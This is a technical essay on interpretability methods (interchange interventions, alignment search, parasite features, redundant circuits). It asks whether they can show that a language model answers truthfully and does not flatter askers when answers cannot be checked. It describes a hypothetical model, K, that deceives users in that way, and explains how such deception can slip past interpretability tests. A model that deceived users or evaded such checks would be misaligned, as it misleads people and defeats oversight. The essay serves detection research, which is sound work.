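The first step, proposing a high-level model, is usually the hardest. Saulus and colleagues describe current practice as hypothesis testing, in which an expert proposes a model and then checks it, and they point out that we can propose a procedure for two-digit addition only because we know how to add. A developer with an alignment target already has a high-level model, because the target is one. But the developer still has to guess how a bad system might work, since only a good guess leads to the swaps that would expose it.

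### The four-question test

The swap that matters for K is one that changes M. The tester starts with four questions that anybody can check, which together cover every combination of T and P. In each, the asker has bet that the capital of Australia is either Canberra or Sydney. The source is a question that nobody can check, such as whether Julius Caesar had a headache on his tenth birthday. The tester takes the activations that carry M in the source and patches them into each of the four checkable questions.

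In the target model, A = T and M has no influence, so it predicts that every answer will stay the same.

| Question | Asker bet on | T | P | Answer of H or K, left alone | Target's prediction with M = 0 | H with M = 0 | K with M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the capital Canberra? | Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the capital Canberra? | Sydney | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the capital Sydney? | Sydney | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
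| Is the capital Sydney? | Canberra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the swap, both systems answer all four questions correctly. After the swap, H matches the prediction in all four cases and K in two, so their IIAs are 100% and 50%. With M set to 0, K tells the person who bet on Sydney that Sydney is the capital.

The test would also catch the more careful K, whose M turns to 1 whenever the hints about the asker's hopes look planted. The tester now sets M directly, so how K interprets the prompt no longer matters, provided that the swap comes after K computes M.

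Other swaps would have missed K. The results depend heavily on which variable the tester replaces and on which questions:

| Variable replaced | Base questions | Source questions | IIA of H | IIA of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checkable | None | 100% | 100% |
| T | Checkable | Checkable | 100% | 100% |
| P | Checkable | Checkable | 100% | 100% |
| M | Checkable | Checkable | 100% | 100% |
| M | Checkable | Uncheckable | 100% | 50% |
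| M | Checkable, with T and P different | Uncheckable | 100% | 0% |

A tester who located T and P perfectly and swapped their values between quiz questions would find that K's answer follows T and ignores P, as the target requires. But this result holds only for M = 1. Looking inside the model therefore doesn't by itself overcome the weakness of quiz questions. The swaps have to include the circumstances in which the bad rule takes over.

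The last two rows describe the same system and the same flaw, yet K's score is 50% in one and 0% in the other. An average over all swaps can be misleading when the harmful cases are rare. *Causal Abstraction* mentions an alternative by Beckers and colleagues that reports the largest disagreement instead. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs into regions where a description works and regions where it fails, which here would separate the questions with T = P from the others.

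H and K are made-up systems, but real networks show the same gap between accuracy and IIA-like scores. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) used images of handwritten digits in a task where ink colour alone always gave the right answer. Image classifiers trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But on interventions that changed a single variable, they disagreed half the time with a model that uses shape, because they had learned to use colour. Researchers can recolour a digit from outside the network, but they cannot reliably change M from outside.

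### What the test presupposes about M

The four-question test works only if the inserted activations carry M, carry nothing else that affects the answer, and include every copy of M that the model uses. Each condition can fail, and some failures are harder to notice than others.

Suppose the activations also carry T, and the source question has T = 0. H then answers "no" to all four questions. It matches the prediction only for the two about Sydney, so its IIA is 50%, the same as K's. The individual answers still distinguish the two systems, since H is wrong on both questions about Canberra and K is wrong where T and P differ. Using several sources would also help, because H's answers would change with the source's T.

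Missing M is worse, because if the tester inserts activations that have nothing to do with M, no answer changes and both systems score 100%. Under the honesty target, M should make no difference to the answer, so a swap that does nothing counts as a success. A direction chosen at random would probably pass. For the same reason, DAS is useless here if the tester trains it on the target itself, since any direction without an effect on the answer satisfies the training objective. A score of 100% is evidence that a system meets the target only if there is separate evidence that the swap changed M.

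A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, could provide part of that evidence by finding activations that reveal whether a question is checkable. But the model may not use the information a probe reads. For example, K might contain two copies of M, one that the probe finds and another that controls the answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions, which they take from earlier work by Harding, for saying that part of a system represents a property in a given task. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. By this standard, H does not represent M at all in the task of answering factual questions, because it makes no use of M there. So the tester needs another task, one in which even an honest model has to use M. An obvious candidate is to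 ask "Could anybody check the answer to this?" If inserting the activations changes the reply to that question from "yes" to "no", they probably do carry M. If the same activations then leave all four factual answers alone, the score of 100% is real evidence. (It is not proof, since the model might use different copies of M for the two tasks.)

A tester can also train DAS on K's rule instead of the target's. The high-level model is then A = M·T + (1 − M)·P, and DAS looks for a subspace that makes the network flatter the asker when the subspace's value comes from an uncheckable question. If it finds one that also works on held-out pairs, the network fails the honesty target. Finding none is some evidence of honesty, though M might be in another layer or need more directions than the tester allowed.

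The tester must also know T. In the four-question test, the model's answers without intervention can stand in for T, but only because H and K both follow T on checkable questions. A system with some third rule might not follow T on those questions.

Even a perfect score on M would cover only part of the target. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention, and does not take into account that model's variables, mechanisms or graph. The huge table of stored answers from earlier passes the four-question test because it contains no M for the swap to change, but it contains no T either. To rule it out, the tester also has to show that replacing T changes the answer. *PLOT* (2026) similarly notes that a high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs evaluated, but does not by itself establish an exact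 or constructive abstraction.

### Which other methods the theory covers

*Causal Abstraction* argues that most methods for studying the inside of networks are special cases of one theory. This helps anyone who has to locate M, because it makes clear which claim each method can support.

| Method | What researchers do | Description in terms of causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Insert activations from another input | Usually an interchange intervention |
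| Path patching | Do the same along chosen connections only | Interchange interventions nested inside one another |
| Causal mediation analysis | Measure how much of an input's effect passes through one part | A chain of three variables: input, part and output |
| Ablation, concept erasure, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing | Disable or scramble parts or connections | An input, an output and a switch that records whether somebody has interfered |
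| Probes, principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and DAS | Look for meaningful directions in the activations | A change of coordinates, ideally a reversible one |
| Activation steering | Add a fixed vector to the activations | An intervention whose value need not come from any input |
| LIME, integrated gradients and other behavioural methods | Estimate how inputs affect outputs | Two variables, input and output |

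The behavioural methods are the least useful for the honesty target. LIME fits a simple model to a system's behaviour near one input, so it gives identical explanations for systems that behave identically, even if their internal mechanisms differ.

Ablation can show that a model uses a concept, but according to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues it does not show how. It can also miss K. If a tester replaces the activations that carry M with their average over a set of quiz questions, K still behaves as though M = 1 and tells the truth.

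Sparse autoencoders represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. This would be a reversible change of coordinates if they reproduced the activations perfectly, but in practice they never do, so a feature labelled "nobody can check this" would at best be an approximate M. Researchers would also have to separately identify which feature, if any, corresponds to M, because training doesn't specify which features the autoencoder should find.

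Steering can also mislead because controlling a model does not show that researchers have found the variable, even though finding the activations that carry it would let them control the model. A steering vector can push activations into states that no input produces. It may even act on activations that have the same value for every input, which an interchange intervention could never change. A team that makes a model more truthful by adding a vector has therefore not yet shown that the vector corresponds to T, or that the model's own answers depend on it.

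## Limiting which translations between network and target are allowed

The result of an interchange intervention depends on which activations the translation map assigns to T, P and M. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains that map to maximize the score. If DAS can use any map, almost every network counts as following almost every rule, so a high score provides hardly any evidence about the network.

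### Rocks and walls

In the 1960s, Putnam suggested that a physical system runs a program if some mapping pairs the system's states with the program's states so that the transitions match. He attacked this idea in 1988, as did John Searle in 1992. In their "triviality arguments", they claimed that a rock or a wall runs any program you like if you can choose the mapping freely.

Suppose a program reads a question, sets T to 1 and answers "yes". A rock warming in the sun is in slightly different physical states at 9:00, 9:01 and 9:02. If we map the first state to "has read the question", the second to "T = 1" and the third to "answers yes", then the rock has run the program under that mapping. Under another mapping, the same states are a move of chess, because the choice of mapping alone determines which program the rock runs.

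The obvious reply is that the rock would have warmed up in the same way if the correct answer had been "no", whereas a system that runs the program would have answered differently. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore required the system to divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the program. Causal abstraction makes a similar demand, because the network and the high-level model must agree under interventions as well as in what actually happens. Geiger and colleagues note that people had presumed such demands would block the triviality arguments.

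### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that for neural networks these demands are not enough. They allow the map to re-code each layer's activations in any reversible way. The tester assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable, swaps those coordinates between inputs, undoes the re-coding and lets the network finish. The theorem is that some re-coding makes the network agree with the algorithm after every such swap, given five assumptions:

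1. The possible inputs are countable, as all strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable a coordinate of its own in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
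5. Without any intervention, the network already gives the right answer on every input.

None of these is very hard to satisfy. The second holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. If the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the re-coding could turn the activations for input n into the coordinates (n, n, n). This is possible because no two inputs share activations. Each coordinate then identifies the input, so any one of them is enough to work out the value of every variable in the algorithm.

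Swapping the first coordinate of input 8 into input 3 gives (8, 3, 3), which no input produces, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. The designer works out what the algorithm would output if its first variable came from input 8 and everything else from input 3. By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network produce that output, and the designer maps (8, 3, 3) to those. There are enough suitable activations for each mixture of coordinates to have its own. The network's output then matches the algorithm's after every swap because the designer has already built the algorithm's outputs into the map. This is the same problem as in the rock example, except that the mapping now also covers what would have happened under other conditions.

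The theorem causes two problems for the honesty target. K, the system that flatters when nobody can check, tells the truth as it represents it on checkable questions and on uncheckable ones where the truth is welcome. H and K give the same answers to all these questions, so on them both systems satisfy the fifth assumption for both rules. If the other assumptions hold too, some map shows K following A = T, even when the tester swaps in M from an uncheckable question, and another map shows the honest H following K's rule. Training DAS on K's rule was meant to catch flatterers, but with an unrestricted map it could also flag honest systems.

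### Untrained networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues' proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone can find them. They acknowledge that the proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting, so they also tried to learn such maps from data.

Their first experiment used the task with two pairs, called hierarchical equality. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units to over 99% accuracy, then tried maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest left the activations unchanged, the next rotated them, and the most flexible passed them through a small reversible neural network. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiments, which suggested that the network kept its two comparisons in the earlier layers. With the neural map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were kept. Even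 on an untrained network with random weights, the neural map reached an IIA of more than 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The second experiment used language models. In indirect object identification, a model reads about two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then a sentence that breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet the neural map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, and since those models could not do the task, the map must have supplied the ability.

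Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. So we can learn something about the network from how simple a working map can be, though not from the fact that one exists.

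Flexible maps don't always succeed. One proposed algorithm for the equality task copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, and its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The neural map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on its training data, probably because it was too small to memorize that many. How much a tester should worry about flexible maps therefore depends on the map's capacity and on the algorithm.

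### Allowing only linear maps

The usual remedy is to permit only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and judgements of truth. One reason for the restriction is that later parts of a network can easily use information that is available linearly. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form.

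Some small networks store variables that no rotation can separate. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and the networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude. A model trained on the board game Othello is a more ambiguous case, since one team found a non-linear representation of the board and another later found a linear one.

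A tester who permits only linear maps is therefore assuming something about how the network stores information, and the test can miss things if that assumption is wrong. If K stores M as an onion, for example, searching for K's rule with rotations would find nothing, and the tester might take this as a sign of honesty. Sutter and colleagues also found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which implies that even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

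They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that exist, but if we allow more complex maps, we have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

### New inputs, untrained networks and the price of complexity

Another response is to place other requirements on the map instead of limiting its form. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about implementation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The map in the proof is useless for prediction, because building it requires already knowing the algorithm's answer to every mixture.

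Holding out some test examples is not enough. The neural map's perfect scores on untrained language models came from examples it had not seen. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of people's names and tested it on a completely different set, IIA was low. Tests of the honesty target should likewise use different topics, askers and ways of hinting at what the asker hopes to hear from those used in training, because success on new questions from the same template proves little.

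A tester can also run the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the map does as well there, its success doesn't depend on what the network learned. This control takes little effort and would have exposed the eight-layer map, but it catches only maps that can do the task by themselves. A map that uses something the network did learn, but for the wrong purpose, would fail on the untrained copy and so look genuine.

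The idea of penalizing complexity predates DAS. When probes were popular, researchers disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. A powerful probe scores higher, but it may have learned the property on its own. Hewitt and Liang proposed controlling for how much a probe could memorise, Pimentel and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and Voita and Titov favoured probes with a short description. According to Sutter and colleagues, this debate was never resolved, and alignment maps have revived it.

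It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a map for its complexity. Suppose a rotation gives a model an IIA of 90% and an eight-layer map gives it 100%. The extra ten points could reflect structure in the model or computation done by the map, and which we conclude depends on how much we penalize each layer. A tester can still report the score for each level of complexity, as the Pythia experiment did, and compare the whole curve with the one for an untrained copy. The curve is more informative than a single score, but it doesn't settle how much complexity to allow.

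### Parasite features

Linear maps can give misleading results even when they are barely more flexible than rotations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that join two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output. Such a map reads from the first direction and writes to the second, so a variable appears to connect them.

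When a variable lies along one direction, a rotation uses that direction for both reading and writing. An invertible linear map allows two different ones, r for reading and w for writing, so the swap between the base's activations h_b and the source's activations h_s becomes

h′ = h_b + (r·h_s − r·h_b)·w.

The only condition is that r·w = 1. For example, a network might have one unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject, as −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. A second unit determines the verb's number, which is singular if the unit is below −1 and plural if it is above 1. Gender never affects the verb. Every subject in the test is singular and sets the second unit to −2.

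Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3). The base is "the man", with activations (−1, −2), and the source is "the woman", with activations (1, −2). The difference along r is 2, so the swap adds 2w = (2, 6) to the base, which gives (1, 4) and makes the verb plural. If both subjects are women, the difference is 0 and nothing changes. On this evidence, the network has a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

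Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. Let d be how far each group stays from the midpoint along the reading direction, s the spread within a group, b the threshold on the steering direction, g the smallest gap between an input and that threshold, and m the largest value that any input reaches on the steering direction. The condition is

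g/s > (m + b)/(2d),

and the two directions must not be parallel. In the example the right-hand side is 1.5, so some map would still work if the gender values within each group varied by as much as 0.6. A second theorem covers rotations. It needs stricter conditions, including d > m + b, because a rotation cannot amplify a small difference into a large one.

They looked for parasites in real models with a map that first rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to just two of the coordinates. One task was the nonsensical rule about gender, under which "The man next to the counter" is followed by "is" and "The woman next to the counter" by "are". With 400 training pairs, the map produced strong effects in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer, swaps raised the probability of the intended verb form relative to the other by a factor of about 17, compared with about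 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium the factor was about 12 for both, so rotations may also find parasites.

That rule is implausible, but the other main task tested a plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The model gets over 99% of these sums right, but earlier work using rotations had failed to find the variable. Training the looser map on 34,400 pairs produced a candidate that passed the swap test on new sums.

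Sutter and colleagues then gathered evidence that this variable was a parasite:

- They moved the activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, the number of a verb's subject, the inputs lay inside the regions that produced the matching outputs.
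- They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount, so its success with 10 was nothing special.
- They removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence that Llama did not need the plane, though not proof.

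Llama may still have a real variable for carrying, in a non-linear form that these maps don't reach.

The remedies discussed so far would do little against parasites. Any reasonable complexity penalty would be small, because a parasite adds only a two-by-two matrix. An untrained copy of the network would probably lack the steering direction, so comparing the two would make the parasite look learned. Testing on new inputs doesn't necessarily help either. In another task, a map made the topic of a review determine its sentiment, so that replacing "breakfast" with "concert" pushed Llama towards the opposite verdict. The training and test reviews shared no nouns or adjectives, but the swap still made the intended verdict about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

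What makes a feature parasitic is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described illusions that combine a direction with no effect on the output and a direction that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. *Parasite Features* avoids part of this argument because its steering directions can be active in ordinary use. However, its definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term it does not define formally. Gender and verb number should clearly be independent of each other.

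That intuition doesn't help with the honesty target, because a model's answer should be related to T. Suppose K is answering uncheckable questions, so its answers follow P, and it represents T without using it. If the true answer to every test question happens to be welcome, K answers them all correctly. A map that reads T and writes to whatever direction makes the model say "yes" or "no" will then make T appear to control the answer, as the target predicts. The tests from the carry experiment are more useful here. If removing T from the activations doesn't change the answers, the model probably doesn't use it. And if the same kind of map can make T control whether the reply is in French, its success with "yes" and "no" is weak evidence that the model uses T.

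### Keeping blocks of coordinates separate

Translations can be restricted in ways other than requiring linearity. A concept may occupy several coordinates, which form a block. Some methods for learning representations can recover each block as a whole but leave its internal coordinates undetermined, a property known as block identifiability. Two training runs may then describe the same block differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which of these changes of description are harmless.

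They start from a representation already divided into blocks, with one high-level variable for each block, and consider only interventions that set whole blocks. A re-coding preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it is a reversible change inside each block followed by a reordering of the coordinates. The tester has to keep track of where each block's coordinates went. The changes inside a block can be arbitrarily non-linear, provided no block's new coordinates depend on another block.

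Their example of a harmful re-coding uses XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. Applied to the honesty target, suppose one unit stores T and another stores P, and somebody re-codes them as

y1 = T XOR P, y2 = P.

No information is lost, since T = y1 XOR y2. But to set T to 0, the tester now has to copy the current value of y2 into y1, so the change to y1 depends on what the asker wants to hear. T also no longer has a unit of its own, because reading it requires both y1 and y2.

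Geiger and colleagues describe a similar oddity in a circuit for the task with two pairs. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no unit for whether the second pair matches, but an observer can deduce this from the other two values. A reversible translation therefore turns the circuit into the standard one, with a variable for each pair. But to change the first variable without changing the second, a tester has to rewire the unit that computes the final answer so that it reads different inputs. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether this circuit implements the standard algorithm. A safety test should not count it as doing so, because a tester who has to rewire the model is no longer testing the model that people will use.

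The theorem of Zaghw and colleagues concerns what is guaranteed for every abstraction, so a particular abstraction may still hold after some mixing. For example, if a variable is the XOR of two coordinates, adding the same outside bit to both leaves the variable unchanged, because the two additions cancel. They also ran a small synthetic experiment with several independently trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They translated high-level interventions into edits to whole blocks, and carried the edits from one autoencoder to another with maps fitted block by block. The edits approximately kept their intended effects.

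A rule against mixing blocks would exclude the map in Sutter, Minder and colleagues' proof, because that map makes every coordinate depend on the whole layer. It would also exclude the gender parasite if gender and verb number were in different blocks. But applying the rule requires identifying the right blocks first. The theorem starts with the blocks given, so it is more useful to a tester who already knows where T is than to one who is still looking for it.

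### Writing the map into the target

"Some map exists under which this model is honest" is a condition that almost any network meets, provided it gives the right answers in the test. It therefore cannot serve as an alignment target. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and the honesty target needs such a class too. One version might be:

A follows T, not P or M, when the tester reads and sets these variables through a rotation of the activations in one layer, with at most four directions per variable. The tester fits the rotation on one set of topics and scores it on others.

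The limit of four is arbitrary, and a rotation is a reasonable default only as long as linear representations remain the norm in language models. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations. Developers should decide which maps to allow before they see the results, because otherwise they can keep loosening the limits until the model passes.

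It also makes sense to use different limits for different purposes. A map that shows the answer following T would clear the model, so it should be strict and pass the checks for parasites. When looking for K's rule, the bigger danger is missing it, so the tester should try looser maps as well. A loose map can find K's rule even in an honest model, so a hit should be treated as a reason to investigate. Some honest models will fail the strict test because they store T in a form that no rotation can isolate. A model that fails should therefore be treated as not yet shown to be honest, rather than as shown to be dishonest.

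## Checking whether other circuits in the same model do the same job

Suppose a tester has settled which maps to allow and has found a circuit that makes K, the system that flatters when nobody can check, base its answer on P, what the asker wants to hear. If the developers disable that circuit but another does the same job, K will go on flattering people while meeting any target that forbids only the first circuit.

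The honesty target requires the answer to depend on T, what the model represents as true, and not on P. A tester can show that the answer depends on T by finding a single route from T to the answer, but showing that it does not depend on P requires ruling out every route from P. Even a perfect understanding of one circuit is not enough for this, because P could still affect the answer through another circuit.

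Suppose a version of K has two flattery circuits, X and Y, and either is enough to make the answer follow P when nobody can check it. The model represents the true answer as "no", and the asker hopes for "yes".

| Circuits disabled | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| X | Yes |
| Y | Yes |
| X and Y | No |

A tester who disables one circuit at a time sees no change and may conclude that neither does anything.

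### Every circuit in a tiny network

Restricting the translation map does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough that they could examine every possible circuit. They used simple maps that read ranges of activation as 0 or 1.

They first ran each possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways its neurons could be interpreted as logic gates, given their activations. There were 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

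They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A perfect IIA therefore didn't show which of the two algorithms the network ran, or where in the network it ran.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decline, because a network with more to learn should use its parts more efficiently. This is mildly encouraging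 for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but they are also far larger than these networks, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

The counts exaggerate the difficulty for a safety test. A working circuit plus one useless connection counts as another circuit, and the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a conflicting explanation. Many of these would be the same at the level of detail that matters for honesty. Also, all the explanations describe a network with one fixed behaviour, whereas the honest H and K behave differently on some questions. Having multiple explanations is more of a problem for telling H from C, the system with a cancelled push towards P, because those two give the same answers.

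### How few neurons are enough

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of selected groups of 12 neurons in four small models. This is feasible because each group has only 4,096 subsets, whereas nobody can list every circuit in a whole language model. The study was a response to a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after 18 neurons were removed. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. The demonstration showed that the chosen neurons mattered, but not whether removing just four of them would have been enough, or whether removing different neurons would have worked just as well.

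Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz recorded activations while the model answered the easier question of who the main character is, then patched the values of 12 neurons into the model's run on the two-step question. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

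The whole group was rarely needed to flip the answer. Four or fewer neurons were enough in 21 of the 28 cases, and a single neuron was enough in eight. In 17 cases, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that each flipped the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between its scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. Yavuz found disjoint subsets in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed. It may also arise partly because the neurons' effects roughly add up. When the margin is small, many small sets of neurons can change which answer scores higher, so two disjoint subsets may be parts of the same mechanism rather than separate mechanisms.

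It seems plausible that a model is less sure of its answers where nobody can check them. If so, a tester should expect more alternatives on those questions than on quiz questions. Yavuz's counts are also incomplete because they cover only subsets of the 12 neurons selected for each question, and neurons outside that group could do the same job.

Another of Yavuz's experiments matters more to anyone looking for T. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals for a country, and setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its margin between them by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the same neurons had a similar effect on reworded and new questions. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that they had found where the model stores the answer.

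But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with values from other capital questions, the margin barely moved, even when the other question had the opposite correct option. The activations were nearly constant from question to question. The model depended on them, but there was no evidence that they carried information about which city was right. A group like this could pass for T in a test that relies on zeroing neurons and comparing them with random ones.

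### Many mechanisms, or many descriptions of one

Two papers from 2026 extend the question from groups of neurons to whole circuits. They share an author, Jingcheng Niu, but their conclusions sound opposite.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, which means finishing a sentence with the right one of two names. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections and required a circuit to work with all other connections set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name higher every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either, though two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks they studied, the overlap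 was between 5% and 11%.

They also give a counting argument for why such pairs should exist. Suppose that each connection contributes a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. Let B be the largest effect of any one connection and D the number of output scores across all the test prompts. If we round effects to the nearest δ, circuits with s connections can have at most

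(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

different effects. A large model contains a huge number of possible circuits of that size. If there are more circuits than effects, at least two circuits must have the same rounded effect, and if there are enough more, some such pair will overlap very little.

The argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and Chen and colleagues have to assume that both agree with the full model. The condition also gets harder to meet as the task gets broader, because D grows with the number of prompts, which makes the number of possible effects grow exponentially.

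In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model should continue a sequence like "A B C D ... A B C" with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. The circuits looked different. In the largest model, circuits for different token-frequency bands shared 37% of their combined connections on average. But circuits from repeated searches within one band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search itself.

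Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between the circuits had any effect. Each band's circuit had some connections that no other band's circuit used. When these were added to the connections that all the circuits shared, accuracy on other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the band they came from. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five test conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal states between bands also worked at least 94% of the time in those models. The researchers concluded that the circuits were different selections from one mechanism.

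Much of the disagreement comes from how each paper defines a different mechanism. Chen and colleagues compare connections. Their two circuits share 64% of their components, though this is partly because each uses about 70% of the model's components. Bayat Makou and colleagues ask whether the parts that differ have different functions.

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Across 20 of Chen and colleagues' circuits, only 11 connections appeared in every one, which they present as evidence that the circuits have almost nothing in common. But those 11 connections alone were enough to get over 90% of the sentences right. That looks a lot like the shared core in the copying task.

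The important question for a safety test is whether the model has independent pathways, each of which would still work without the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish this from two other reasons why circuits vary: the search is unstable, and several subgraphs can describe the same computation. They say their evidence is consistent with independent pathways, but that proving they exist would require disabling several circuits. Chen and colleagues go further and claim that their alternative circuits are all active while the model runs normally.

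One of the paper's results counts against the two circuits being independent pathways. Removing the smaller circuit left 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. If the larger circuit were an independent pathway, it should have kept the model working. The result doesn't rule out independent pathways, because the 96 missing connections may have been essential and the search favoured circuits whose removal would break the task. Still, a circuit that works with everything else switched off may not work as a backup in the full model.

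Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could find two mechanisms where two exist. They trained small transformers in which the first token determined whether the model copied from the prompt or answered from a memorised table. This structure matches K's, with the token in the role of M, the model's sense that somebody can check. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The circuits the method then found for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is encouraging for detecting K, but the researchers knew which prompts belonged to which rule, while a tester looking for K has to guess.

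### Variants of one task

The choice of task also explains part of the disagreement. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, complexity or kind of item in four tasks, then checked whether a circuit found on one variant explained the model's behaviour on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction only for 86, and in neither for 7.

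All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways. That task is close to Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task. For indirect object identification, the task Chen and colleagues used, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways. So copying may well have one mechanism and choosing between names several.

Other results on the same task fit this. Chen and colleagues found a chain of three connections that got 86.7% of sentences right on its own, and when they forbade the search to use those connections, it found no circuit that reached 80%. But when they separated the sentences by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each order without the chain. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2's circuits clustered by name order. The attention heads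 received different signals in different clusters, so even two circuits made of the same heads may work differently.

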